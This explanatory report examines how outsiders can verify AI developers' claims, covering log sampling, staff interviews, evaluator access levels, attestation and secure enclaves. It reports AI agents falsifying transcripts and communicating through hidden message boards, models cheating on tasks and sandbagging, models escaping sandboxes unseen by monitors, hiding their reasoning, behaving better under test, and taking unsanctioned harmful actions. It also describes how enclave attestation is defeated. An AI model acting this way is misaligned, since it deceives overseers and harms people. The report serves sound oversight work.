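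Sampling works less well for rare events. If only ten of the 10,000 logs are incriminating, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of including at least one, and the reviewer would need to read about 2,600 to raise that to 95%. If only one is incriminating, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Finding 300 harmless logs is therefore decent evidence that staff did not routinely ignore alarms, but the sample could easily have missed a few cases in which they did.

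The reviewer also has to recognise incriminating logs. If a tired reader or an unreliable AI agent spots only half of them, the 95% in the first example falls to about 78%.

All these figures assume that the reviewer draws from the full set of logs. If the developer picks the 300 logs, it can pick harmless ones, and the chance of finding anything may be zero. The same is true if the developer deletes the 100 bad logs and lets the reviewer draw freely from the other 9,900, although this looks much fairer and the reviewer could truthfully report having chosen every log at random. Deleting only 90 of the 100 would still cut the chance of detection from 95% to about 26%.

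For this kind of claim, a complete list matters more than a visit, because the calculation does not depend on where the reviewer is. A reviewer drawing from the doctored list would find nothing even in the developer's office, but one with the full list would probably find the problem from another country.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information that the company provides. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level.

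### Checking that the list is complete

A reviewer can compare the number of logs a developer hands over with a total recorded by a separate system. If that system recorded 10,000 agent runs and the developer hands over 9,900 logs, the developer has to explain the difference. This check catches only crude deletion, because the developer could replace the 100 missing logs with 100 harmless ones. A reviewer can apply the same idea to hardware by comparing a company's computing use with the training runs it declared.

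An independent list of individual events is better. The reviewer draws 300 entries from that list and asks the developer for the matching logs. If the developer has deleted 100 of the 10,000 logs, the chance of finding at least one gap is again about 95%, so the developer can no longer hide events by deleting their logs. METR did something close to this when it drew messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. But its list was not fully independent, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records.

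Hugging Face had a record that OpenAI did not control, and METR used Hugging Face's account to check one of OpenAI's statements. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack took place on 13 July, and Hugging Face reported cutting off access that day. Other companies will hold such records only when a developer's systems interact with theirs. A model that misbehaves entirely inside the developer's network may leave no trace outside it.

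The developer can also keep logs in a form that exposes later changes. One common method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data that changes if the data change. Each log entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the previous hash, so altering or deleting an old entry changes every later hash. If the developer sends the latest hash to an outsider every day, it cannot rewrite last month's entries without causing a mismatch with the hashes the outsider holds. The developer should also send a hash of the full list of logs before the reviewer draws a sample, so that it cannot remove the chosen logs unnoticed.

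A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones. It would have given little protection against the falsified transcripts at OpenAI, because the agents interfered with the information before it reached the log. It also does not cover systems that nobody connected to it. A reviewer therefore needs to find out which systems exist, and the staff are usually the best source.

Interviews work better if the reviewer chooses whom to see and talks to each person separately. Suppose three engineers each explain where their team discusses alarms from the monitoring system. If one mentions a message channel missing from the company's list, the reviewer has found a gap that sampling from the list could not have revealed. Separate conversations also make it harder for staff to coordinate their answers, although they may have done so beforehand.

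At OpenAI, METR used interviews partly to find out how the company had put the datasets together. Several researchers also said the models involved had been setting up improvised message boards since at least May, well before the period OpenAI had set for the investigation. METR could not have learned this from the transcripts it received, because nearly all of them dated from 7 July or later.

Staff may still hold back. Homewood and colleagues expect some to fear retaliation and others to worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement or lowering the company's value, and so their own pay. They also cite research, though, suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. They recommend private interviews, anonymous surveys and protection for whistleblowers. Privacy is harder to guarantee on video calls because, as drug regulators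 found, someone off camera may be listening.

### Visits when the records are digital

Sending someone to a developer's offices to read its records may seem pointless if they are nearly all digital. The OpenAI investigation partly supports this view. The investigators worked in OpenAI's building, but much of their work was analysing files the company had exported for them, which they could have done anywhere if OpenAI had let the files leave. Because it did not, they could not fully confirm some details that they added to the report after leaving the premises.

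But digital records are also easy to leave out. A folder that the reviewer has no permission to open may not appear in a search. A reviewer in the office may notice an engineer using a dashboard that is not on the company's list, or hear a colleague mention an incident that has no report. Homewood and colleagues also warn that staff who know a reviewer will read their messages may move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no record. Remote access to every file would not recover those discussions, though a reviewer who attended the team's meetings might learn of them.

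A visitor gets these benefits only with some freedom to look around. METR's team at OpenAI had to request data even while in the building, much as a remote reviewer would. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving METR researchers an employee's level of access to its internal systems for safety reviews. A reviewer with that access can search for records that the company hasn't offered.

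## Testing an AI model through remote access

Records can show how a developer's staff handled a model, but outside evaluators usually have to run the model to learn what it can do. They mostly do this remotely, through an API.

### From request to result

The developer first gives the evaluator a credential for its API, often for an unreleased version of the model. The evaluator's computer then sends a request containing the test question, any background instructions and settings such as the maximum length of the answer. The developer's safety filter (also called a classifier) may block a request that looks dangerous. Otherwise, the model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. A second filter may check the answer before the server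 returns it.

Evaluators run each task many times because a model's results can vary randomly between attempts. Six successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 12% to 54%, so a short test can leave a lot of doubt.

To test an agent, the evaluator connects the model to a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it use tools. The model may then respond with a command, such as an instruction to run some code. The scaffold runs the command in a sandbox on the evaluator's machines and sends the result back as a new request. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times, and the model stays on the developer's servers throughout.

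Scoring the result can take judgement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating attempts.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level sets how deeply evaluators can access the model, how much information they get about it, and how long they have. Each also includes everything in the level before it. The table lists the main items, and "fine-tuning" there means training the model further on chosen examples.

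| Level | What the tester can do | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, its earlier checkpoints and versions without safety training; read its reasoning; switch filters off | The system prompt (standing instructions), the safeguards and how well they perform, hazardous topics in the training data | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 (grey-box) | See token probabilities; change how the software picks tokens; fine-tune the model; see how the filters respond | The methods behind the developer's own tests, and how it configures the model's tools | At least 20 business days |
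| AL3 (white-box) | Read and change activations; use gradients; choose the goal of fine-tuning; test the filters separately | Full internal test reports and transcripts, and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

People do not yet use these labels consistently. Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but put access to the model's raw reasoning in AL2, so anyone who reports "AL1 access" should also say whether the tester could read the reasoning.

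With AL1 access, a tester can find out whether a model is unable to answer a question or is refusing to. Suppose a model correctly answers 10% of a set of questions about growing a dangerous virus. The tester then switches off the filters and puts the same questions to a version without safety training. If that version gets 70% right, the safeguards caused most of the first version's failures.

With AL2 access, a tester can measure rare behaviour directly from token probabilities. Suppose a model picks the harmful option in a multiple-choice question once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who sees only answers would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing that choice at least once, while one who sees token probabilities can read the 0.01% probability from a single response. This is harder with long answers, because the model could word the same harmful advice in a huge number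 of ways, each with its own tiny probability.

Fine-tuning helps expose sandbagging, in which a model performs below its real ability. The tester trains the model on a few correct answers and repeats the test. If the score jumps, the model probably already had the knowledge, since a few examples could hardly have taught it the subject.

AL3 access allows a tester to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's activations. The tester tells the model to try its best on one set of questions and to fail deliberately on another, and records the activations for both. The tester then trains a simple statistical program, called a probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, and runs it while the model takes the real test. A warning from the probe would justify a closer look but would not prove sandbagging, because the probe may have learned to recognise the instruction to fail rather than deliberate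 failure in general.

### The 2024 argument against black-box testing

Two years before these levels appeared, outside testers of the leading closed models had only black-box access and limited documentation, as far as the public knew. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that rigorous audits need more than this.

Their main reason was that testers cannot try every possible input to a model, so they have to guess which ones matter. Guessing can fail badly if the model has a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. If the trigger is a particular sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^25 sequences to try.

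A black-box tester cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can also fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve this, because language models' explanations tend not to match how they reached their answers. Black-box testers also cannot fine-tune the model to see whether its safety measures hold up. Researchers have found that training on a small number of harmful examples can almost entirely undo such measures.

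Google took nearly the opposite view in 2021. While lobbying over the EU's AI Act, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input and output testing as an example. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

The argument for white-box access is hard to fault in principle, because a white-box tester can run every test that a black-box tester can, and more. With enough time and skill, the deeper access cannot make the result worse, though how much it improves the result is a separate question. Some of the 2024 criticism is also out of date, because developers now often give evaluators versions of their models without safeguards, which partly separates the model from its filters.

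### Whether deeper access changes the findings

The best evidence that deeper access helps comes from models whose weights are public, since researchers can try every method on them. By intervening in these models' internals, researchers have uncovered dangerous abilities that questioning missed. But according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model by January 2026.

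The work on open models does not show how often more access would have changed the verdict of an outside test of a closed frontier model. Researchers could estimate this by hiding known faults in several models, giving separate teams equal time but different levels of access, and counting the faults each team finds.

A recent experiment by AISI suggests how much an observer of outward behaviour can miss. Researchers told models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked only their actions. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the work, reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 made succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to take part in 64% of the runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that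 needed the most complicated actions.

Reading a model's written reasoning can help, but it may be becoming less useful. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the limit was problems that would take such a student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected. If so, the case for access to activations gets stronger, because a model that writes out no steps still has to compute the answer in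 its activations.

Some tests, however, are limited by a shortage of hard tasks, which deeper access, such as to token probabilities, would not fix. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It said it would need more hard tasks to establish one by testing alone. For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR's own tests only supplemented this information.

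### What evaluators received in 2026

For the test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR API access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails) and the raw chain of thought. It also answered questions about the model. This was AL1 access under the January taxonomy.

Anthropic gave METR ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and let it see the model's reasoning. METR also had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and ran five tasks on it (METR, 2026). The EU's code of practice suggests 20 business days for most model evaluations, but ten is more than AISI and Apollo Research had in 2025, when each got less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluators with a week or two mostly have to reuse existing tests, and have little time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong.

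Government institutes have had somewhat deeper access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the safeguards worked and their known weaknesses. AISI has also tested Anthropic's models with safeguards disabled.

The developers kept some control over what METR published. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries for its system cards (the reports that accompany new models), though METR approved the final text.

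Deeper access can come with tighter limits on publication. In autumn 2026 METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using much more internal information than it gets for a routine model test. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so that it would not help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which of them depended on redacted material. Readers got a better-informed judgement than an API test could support, but had less chance to check it. METR (2026) later published findings on Mythos 5.2, based on API access and some information from Anthropic, and referred readers to this assessment for its broader view.

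### White-box tests without a visit

Outsiders can run white-box tests through an API while the weights stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues call the fullest version of this "de facto white-box" access. They say it lets testers do everything that full white-box access does except copy the model's parameters.

The sandbagging probe described above could work this way. The tester sends the two sets of questions and a short program. The developer's servers run the questions through the model, record the activations and train the probe, and the tester gets back only the probe's score for each answer. Keeping the activations on the developer's servers protects its secrets and avoids transferring large amounts of data. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 activations per token, and each activation takes up two bytes. A single transcript of 10,000 tokens would then generate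 20 gigabytes.

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists many other tests that need some access to a model's internals. For instance, a tester can erase a concept such as gender from the model's internal representation and see whether the model's decisions change. All of these tests are computations, so their results don't depend on where the tester is.

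Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation for security reasons, although they considered it unfeasible when they wrote. A remote connection gives attackers another way in, and a remote tester still needs proof that the developer ran the program on the right model. Both are reasons to consider a visit, even though the tests can be run from anywhere.

### Why developers limit access

Developers' first concern is losing trade secrets. A skilled tester may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its design from token probabilities alone. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

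A malicious evaluator could also use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack, and a list of tricks that defeat the filters would be dangerous if it leaked. Arranging access takes staff time, and a long test can delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and should first show that they can protect it.

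*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* answers most of these points with precautions that other industries already use. Developers can give evaluators accounts that expire, limit their access to what the job requires, log everything they do and have them sign confidentiality agreements. The paper describes AL2 as "clearly within reach" for frontier companies. It also argues that deeper access can partly make up for a short test, because evaluators who can see token probabilities need fewer runs to get precise results.

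If the developer decides what information is necessary, evaluators face the same risk of omissions as METR did in its document reviews. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, describe a stalemate in which developers restrict access because of security concerns, leaving evaluators without the information they need for an effective assessment.

An incident at AISI in July 2026 gave developers a stronger reason for caution. AISI was testing Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, with Anthropic's cyber safeguards disabled and internet access deliberately enabled. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*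 (2026) reports that it has since tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing around the end of September.

The evaluator's containment failed in this incident, and no confidentiality agreement would have prevented that. But developers have not shown that they contain agents any better, since OpenAI's agents broke out of one of its own tests in the same month. The incident is a stronger argument for strict containment wherever someone tests a powerful agent than for keeping outsiders away.

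### Models that recognise tests

Inspectors want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use, but it may behave differently during a test if it can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one alignment test before the release of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered whether it was being evaluated. Evaluators can therefore no longer assume that a model has not considered this, though the figure does not show how often the model concluded it was in a test or whether it changed its behaviour as a result.

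Anthropic's measurements come closer to showing an effect. Its investigators used tools that read a model's internal states to look for cases where the model treated a situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. They found this in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit of Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. These tools can pick up awareness that the model never puts into words, which a black-box tester would miss. However, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company says little or nothing about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

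A small experiment on the related Claude Fable 5.2 did measure a change in behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When the experimenter added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and tested only one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

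If the effect is real, running more tests will not remove it. Suppose a model cheats on 30% of the tasks it classifies as real and 5% of those it classifies as tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. Evaluators will measure a cheating rate of 7.5%, a quarter of the rate in real use. Running 100 times as many tests would make that estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 30%. Moving the evaluators into the developer's offices would not help either, because the model would receive the same questions.

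A model may also make the opposite mistake and do harm because it takes a real situation for a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI incident in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were not real. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

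A model may behave better when it detects a test, and access to its internals can partly address this. Tlaie and Farrell describe steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's activations that push its behaviour in a chosen direction. An evaluator could try to suppress the pattern associated with being tested and then repeat the task. If the model cheats more, the original result probably overstated how well it behaves. The evaluator should also try random adjustments of the same size to check whether any disturbance has the same effect.

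Evaluators can also make tests look more like real work, or examine records of real work. Information about monitoring may still change how a model acts in real work. 凤凰网 reports that when OpenAI told its agents about a monitor, they wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning.

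## Confirming remotely which model and software are being examined

Inspectors who work through an API have to trust the developer about which model, filters and settings produced the answers. The developer might get this wrong by mistake, for instance if its servers send some requests to an older version at busy times. It could also deceive inspectors by giving them a more cautious model than the one it sells or uses internally.

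In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem among companies that sell access to other developers' models and can save money by secretly serving a cheaper one. Such a company could recognise common test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking a model to identify itself is little help, because several models that the researchers gave a hidden instruction to call themselves Meta's LLaMA generally did so.

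### Committing to one set of weights

A developer can commit to one version of a model by giving the inspector a hash of the weights, the same kind of short code that can protect logs from later changes. The developer runs the weights file, which may be hundreds of gigabytes, through a standard function such as SHA-256 and gets a code of 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code. The code reveals nothing useful about the weights, so the developer can safely publish it.

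Suppose a developer gives an inspector a model's hash in March, the inspector tests the model, and the developer releases a product in April. A matching hash for the released file shows that the weights are the same as those tested, whereas further training would have changed the hash. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, and a changed hash would be a simple trigger.

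However, the hash can change even if the model behaves almost exactly as before. For example, developers often round a model's weights to save memory, and this quantisation changes the hash. A developer may therefore have to commit to several approved versions. The filters, system prompt and tools also need their own hashes, because the hash of the weights doesn't cover them.

A more serious limitation is that a hash does not show which file a server is using. The developer could send the inspector the hash of one model and use another to answer the inspector's questions. To rule this out, something that the developer doesn't control has to calculate the hash on the machine that gives the answers.

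### Attestation

In attestation, the processor signs a statement of what software it is running. As *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

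When the machine starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. For example, the firmware hashes the operating system, which then hashes the program that runs the model. The chip signs a report containing all these hashes. To stop the developer from reusing an old report, the inspector sends a random number (a nonce) that the new report must include. The report also contains an encryption key that the machine created when it started. The inspector uses this key to set up the connection, so the questions go to the machine that produced the report rather than to a different one.

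A list of hashes is of little use unless the inspector knows what software each hash represents. The usual solution is a reproducible build, in which the source code is public and anyone who compiles it gets an identical file with an identical hash. The inspector can compile the code or rely on someone else who has. If the operator has substituted different software, one honest person can expose the change by compiling the public code and publishing the mismatch.

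Nobody outside the chip company can rebuild the lowest layers of firmware, because the source code is secret. Inspectors have to trust AMD or Intel for these layers, but they already trust the same company to vouch for the signature. The firmware is also the same for every customer, so a machine's operator cannot alter it to fool one inspector.

Attestation covers the weights only if the attested software also hashes them while loading them and reports the hash. The inspector needs a second hash to compare it with, such as the one the developer committed to in March. Without that second hash, the inspector knows that a particular program ran on some set of weights, but not whose weights they were. Cai and colleagues therefore call for ways to distribute or verify model hashes.

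### Keeping both sides' secrets

Inspectors too have something to keep secret, their test questions. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, even by accident, and the next model's score will mean little. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models it examined. Testing through an ordinary API exposes the questions, because they reach the developer's servers in readable form. Giving the inspector a copy of the weights would avoid this, but developers refuse to do it.

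A secure enclave, which is a protected part of a processor, can protect both the questions and the weights. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The machine's owner should be unable to read the contents, even by examining the memory chips. Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used for AI, was the first graphics chip to offer this protection.

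The encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the questions out, so both sides have to approve every program that will run there. This is awkward when the programs are trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts use only operations from an agreed list. Operations on the list, such as adding two tables of numbers, cannot send anything over a network. Software in the enclave checks that the hidden code uses only listed operations.

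Suppose a government institute wants to ask a developer's unreleased model 500 secret questions about nerve agents. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* uses PySyft, software from the non-profit OpenMined, and the session would go as follows.

1. The institute or the developer rents a cloud machine with an enclave and starts the agreed software. Whoever rents the machine can switch it off but has no other special power over it.
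2. Both sides ask the chip for a signed report and check it separately.
3. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a dummy, such as a fake model or a few invented questions. The other side uses it to write and test its code.
4. The developer uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. The institute uploads its questions and scoring code. All of this travels over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
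5. Each side reads the other's code, apart from the hidden parts, and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed should get them. It then shuts down.

| | Developer | Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Sends | Weights and the code that runs the model | Questions and scoring code |
| Sees | The institute's code, except the hidden parts, and any results it is due | The developer's code, except the hidden parts, and the answers or scores |
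| Never sees | The questions | The weights |
| Must still trust | The chip maker, and that the approved code and results do not leak the weights | The chip maker, whoever has physical control of the machine, and that the weights are the right ones unless it has a hash to check |

The cloud company sees only encrypted data going in and out. According to Trask and colleagues, it would have to collude with the chip maker to read that data. That is reassuring if the cloud company is independent of the developer.

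### Trials of enclaves

OpenMined first tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a deliberately small test on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. The test used GPT-2, a public model from 2019 with at most 1.5 billion parameters, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's secret questions.

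The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest writing, checking and approving the computation. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and wanted something like the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection. The trial did not hide the model's design, which a real developer would want to keep secret. It also did not settle whether information could leak through the timing of messages between chips when a model needs many chips.

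OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial had no real secrets to protect. A trial that Google announced in August 2026 involved real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) report that outsiders tested a Gemini Flash Lite model without seeing its weights, and that Google could not see the testers' questions. AVERI used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate, and no model had processed these prompts before. They covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in the Singaporean context.

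This is good evidence that a company and an outside evaluator can agree to put real secrets into the same enclave, but weaker evidence that the evaluator no longer has to trust the company. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the services that signed and verified the attestation report. Outsiders could not fully reproduce the operating system builds, because these require private signing keys. Google also kept some proprietary code in the software that ran the model, since replacing it would have taken too much engineering work. AVERI knew it could not inspect all of that code or check it against the list of safe operations, and accepted the arrangement.

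The published account also doesn't describe any check that the weights in the enclave matched those behind Google's public service. The trial was meant to keep the questions and the weights secret, which it could do without showing that the tested model was the released one.

The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many chips. One with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 25 H100s just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to extend the method to large clusters.

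Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested a much larger model in enclaves: GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes the trial, which ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips and used a tool that copies out the model's activations as it runs. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so the trial did not have to protect a real secret. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves and has an interest in a good result.

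The encryption made the white-box test 33–38% slower, compared with about 5–7% for ordinary use. Nearly all the extra delay came from how the tool ran the model. Normally the main processor records the hundreds of operations needed for each token and has the graphics chip replay them with a single instruction. The tool can't copy activations during a replay, so the main processor has to send the operations one at a time, and in an enclave encryption slightly delays each one. McCann-Sayles and Verma think a better tool could avoid much of this delay by using the slow method only for the layers the inspector wants to see.

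Cai and colleagues found a similarly modest slowdown for black-box use. On an H100 running a model with eight billion parameters, the enclave cut output by about 15% when the server handled one request at a time, and by 3% when it handled 64. A slowdown of this size would be tolerable for an inspection. The time lawyers and engineers spend agreeing on the code is a bigger obstacle, and Trask and colleagues call it the main bottleneck. NIST, the American standards agency, is nonetheless working with OpenMined on evaluations that use PySyft.

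### Statistical tests for a swapped model

If a developer offers no attestation, an inspector can still look for signs of a different model in the answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random. When a user asks for a random number, each model gives certain numbers more often, and those numbers differ between models. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on this, which sends five simple prompts 50 times each and compares the 250 replies with 5,000 stored replies from a trusted source.

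Suppose the genuine model picks the number 7 in 600 of 1,000 replies to one of the prompts, while the suspect server picks it in 20 of 50. If both were running the same model, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about once in 200 comparisons. The method combines the evidence from all five prompts and raises an alarm if a server running the genuine model would produce a result at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time.

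Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another. For the four claimed models they examined more closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five cents per audit. But that rate is an average over 15 substitutes and only one honest server, so a test that detected every substitute but wrongly flagged the honest server 5% of the time would still be right 99.7% of the time. An inspector who ran such a test daily on an honest server would get a false alarm about every 20 days, so a single alarm is a reason to repeat the test and ask questions.

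A provider that swaps only some of the answers is harder to catch. Cai and colleagues found that one established test did little better than chance when a quantised version of the model supplied 20% of the answers. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a more sensitive method, which requires the inspector to have a copy of the claimed model and use it to calculate how improbable each answer is. Honest providers choose different settings, such as how much randomness to allow, but these tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for the overall shift. It then counts the answers that are still very improbable. With 200 requests, it raises an alarm when the count exceeds a threshold of between five and eight, depending on the model and the type of request.

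Mei and colleagues tested this on 26 honest providers and 16 combinations of substitute model and request type. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% for any honest provider. When 10% of the answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations. The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the claimed model. In one combination, it detected that older release no more than 7% of the time, even when a quarter of the answers came from it. This is a serious weakness for inspections, because a developer that wanted to mislead an inspector would probably use a model closely related to the one it claimed to be running.

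An inspector with a copy of the model could instead try to reproduce the answers exactly, but this rarely works because rounding varies slightly with the hardware and with how many other requests the server is handling. In one study, researchers ran the same prompt 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off and got 80 different answers. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) made the comparison workable by having the provider and the checker use the same random seed, a number that fixes the random choices. More than 98% of the tokens then matched. Within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from one with its weights rounded to four bits.

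Outside inspectors of closed models don't have the weights, so the methods that need a copy of the model are of limited use to them. They could in principle run the comparison in an enclave that holds the developer's copy. The random-choice test needs only the model's answers, so an inspector could record the pattern of answers before release and later check whether the public product shows the same pattern. However, Miao and colleagues found that even small changes to a model's settings can make the test report a mismatch. A developer could also easily recognise 50 identical requests for a random number and send them to the model the inspector expects.

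### Attacks by whoever holds the machine

Attestation fails if someone extracts a chip's signing key. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology disclosed an attack that does this, TEE.fail. (TEE stands for "trusted execution environment", another name for an enclave.) According to SecurityWeek, the attacker puts a small device between the processor and its memory to record the traffic. The attacker must also compromise the operating system, and the attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025).

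The researchers obtained signing keys from Intel and AMD machines, including fully updated machines that still had trusted status. The Hacker News (2025) quoted them as saying that the keys also let an attacker get round Nvidia's protection and run AI models outside any enclave. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, reports that they forged an attestation with nonsensical hashes and that it passed at Intel's highest level of trust. Neither Intel nor AMD thinks its chips should have to withstand this kind of physical attack. Intel cannot fix the weakness with a firmware update, and AMD has no plans to issue one.

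For most users of cloud computing, the attack would require an intruder in the data centre. In an inspection, the developer may own the data centre, and its engineers could attach such a device whenever they liked. Attestation is therefore weakest against the developer, the party the inspector has most reason to doubt. It still helps against honest mistakes and casual dishonesty, because deceiving the inspector would require tampering with hardware, which is harder to excuse than misconfiguring a server.

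One way to reduce the risk is to run the test in a data centre belonging to a company with no stake in the result. Another is to use hardware that shows signs of tampering. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments should aim for this, as in nuclear inspections, because they cannot expect tamper-proof hardware. Someone would still have to check the machine for those signs, possibly in person.

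In theory, a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the weights, and inspectors would not have to trust the chip. But Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that one such system would need about 23 days to commit to the calculation and 18 more to prove it, for a single 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters.

### Machines outside the test

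Even perfect attestation covers only the machines that provide it. Suppose a developer has 10,000 servers and an inspector runs an attested test on eight of them. The inspector learns only what those eight were running during the test. The public product might run different weights on thousands of others, and staff might use an undeclared model on the rest.

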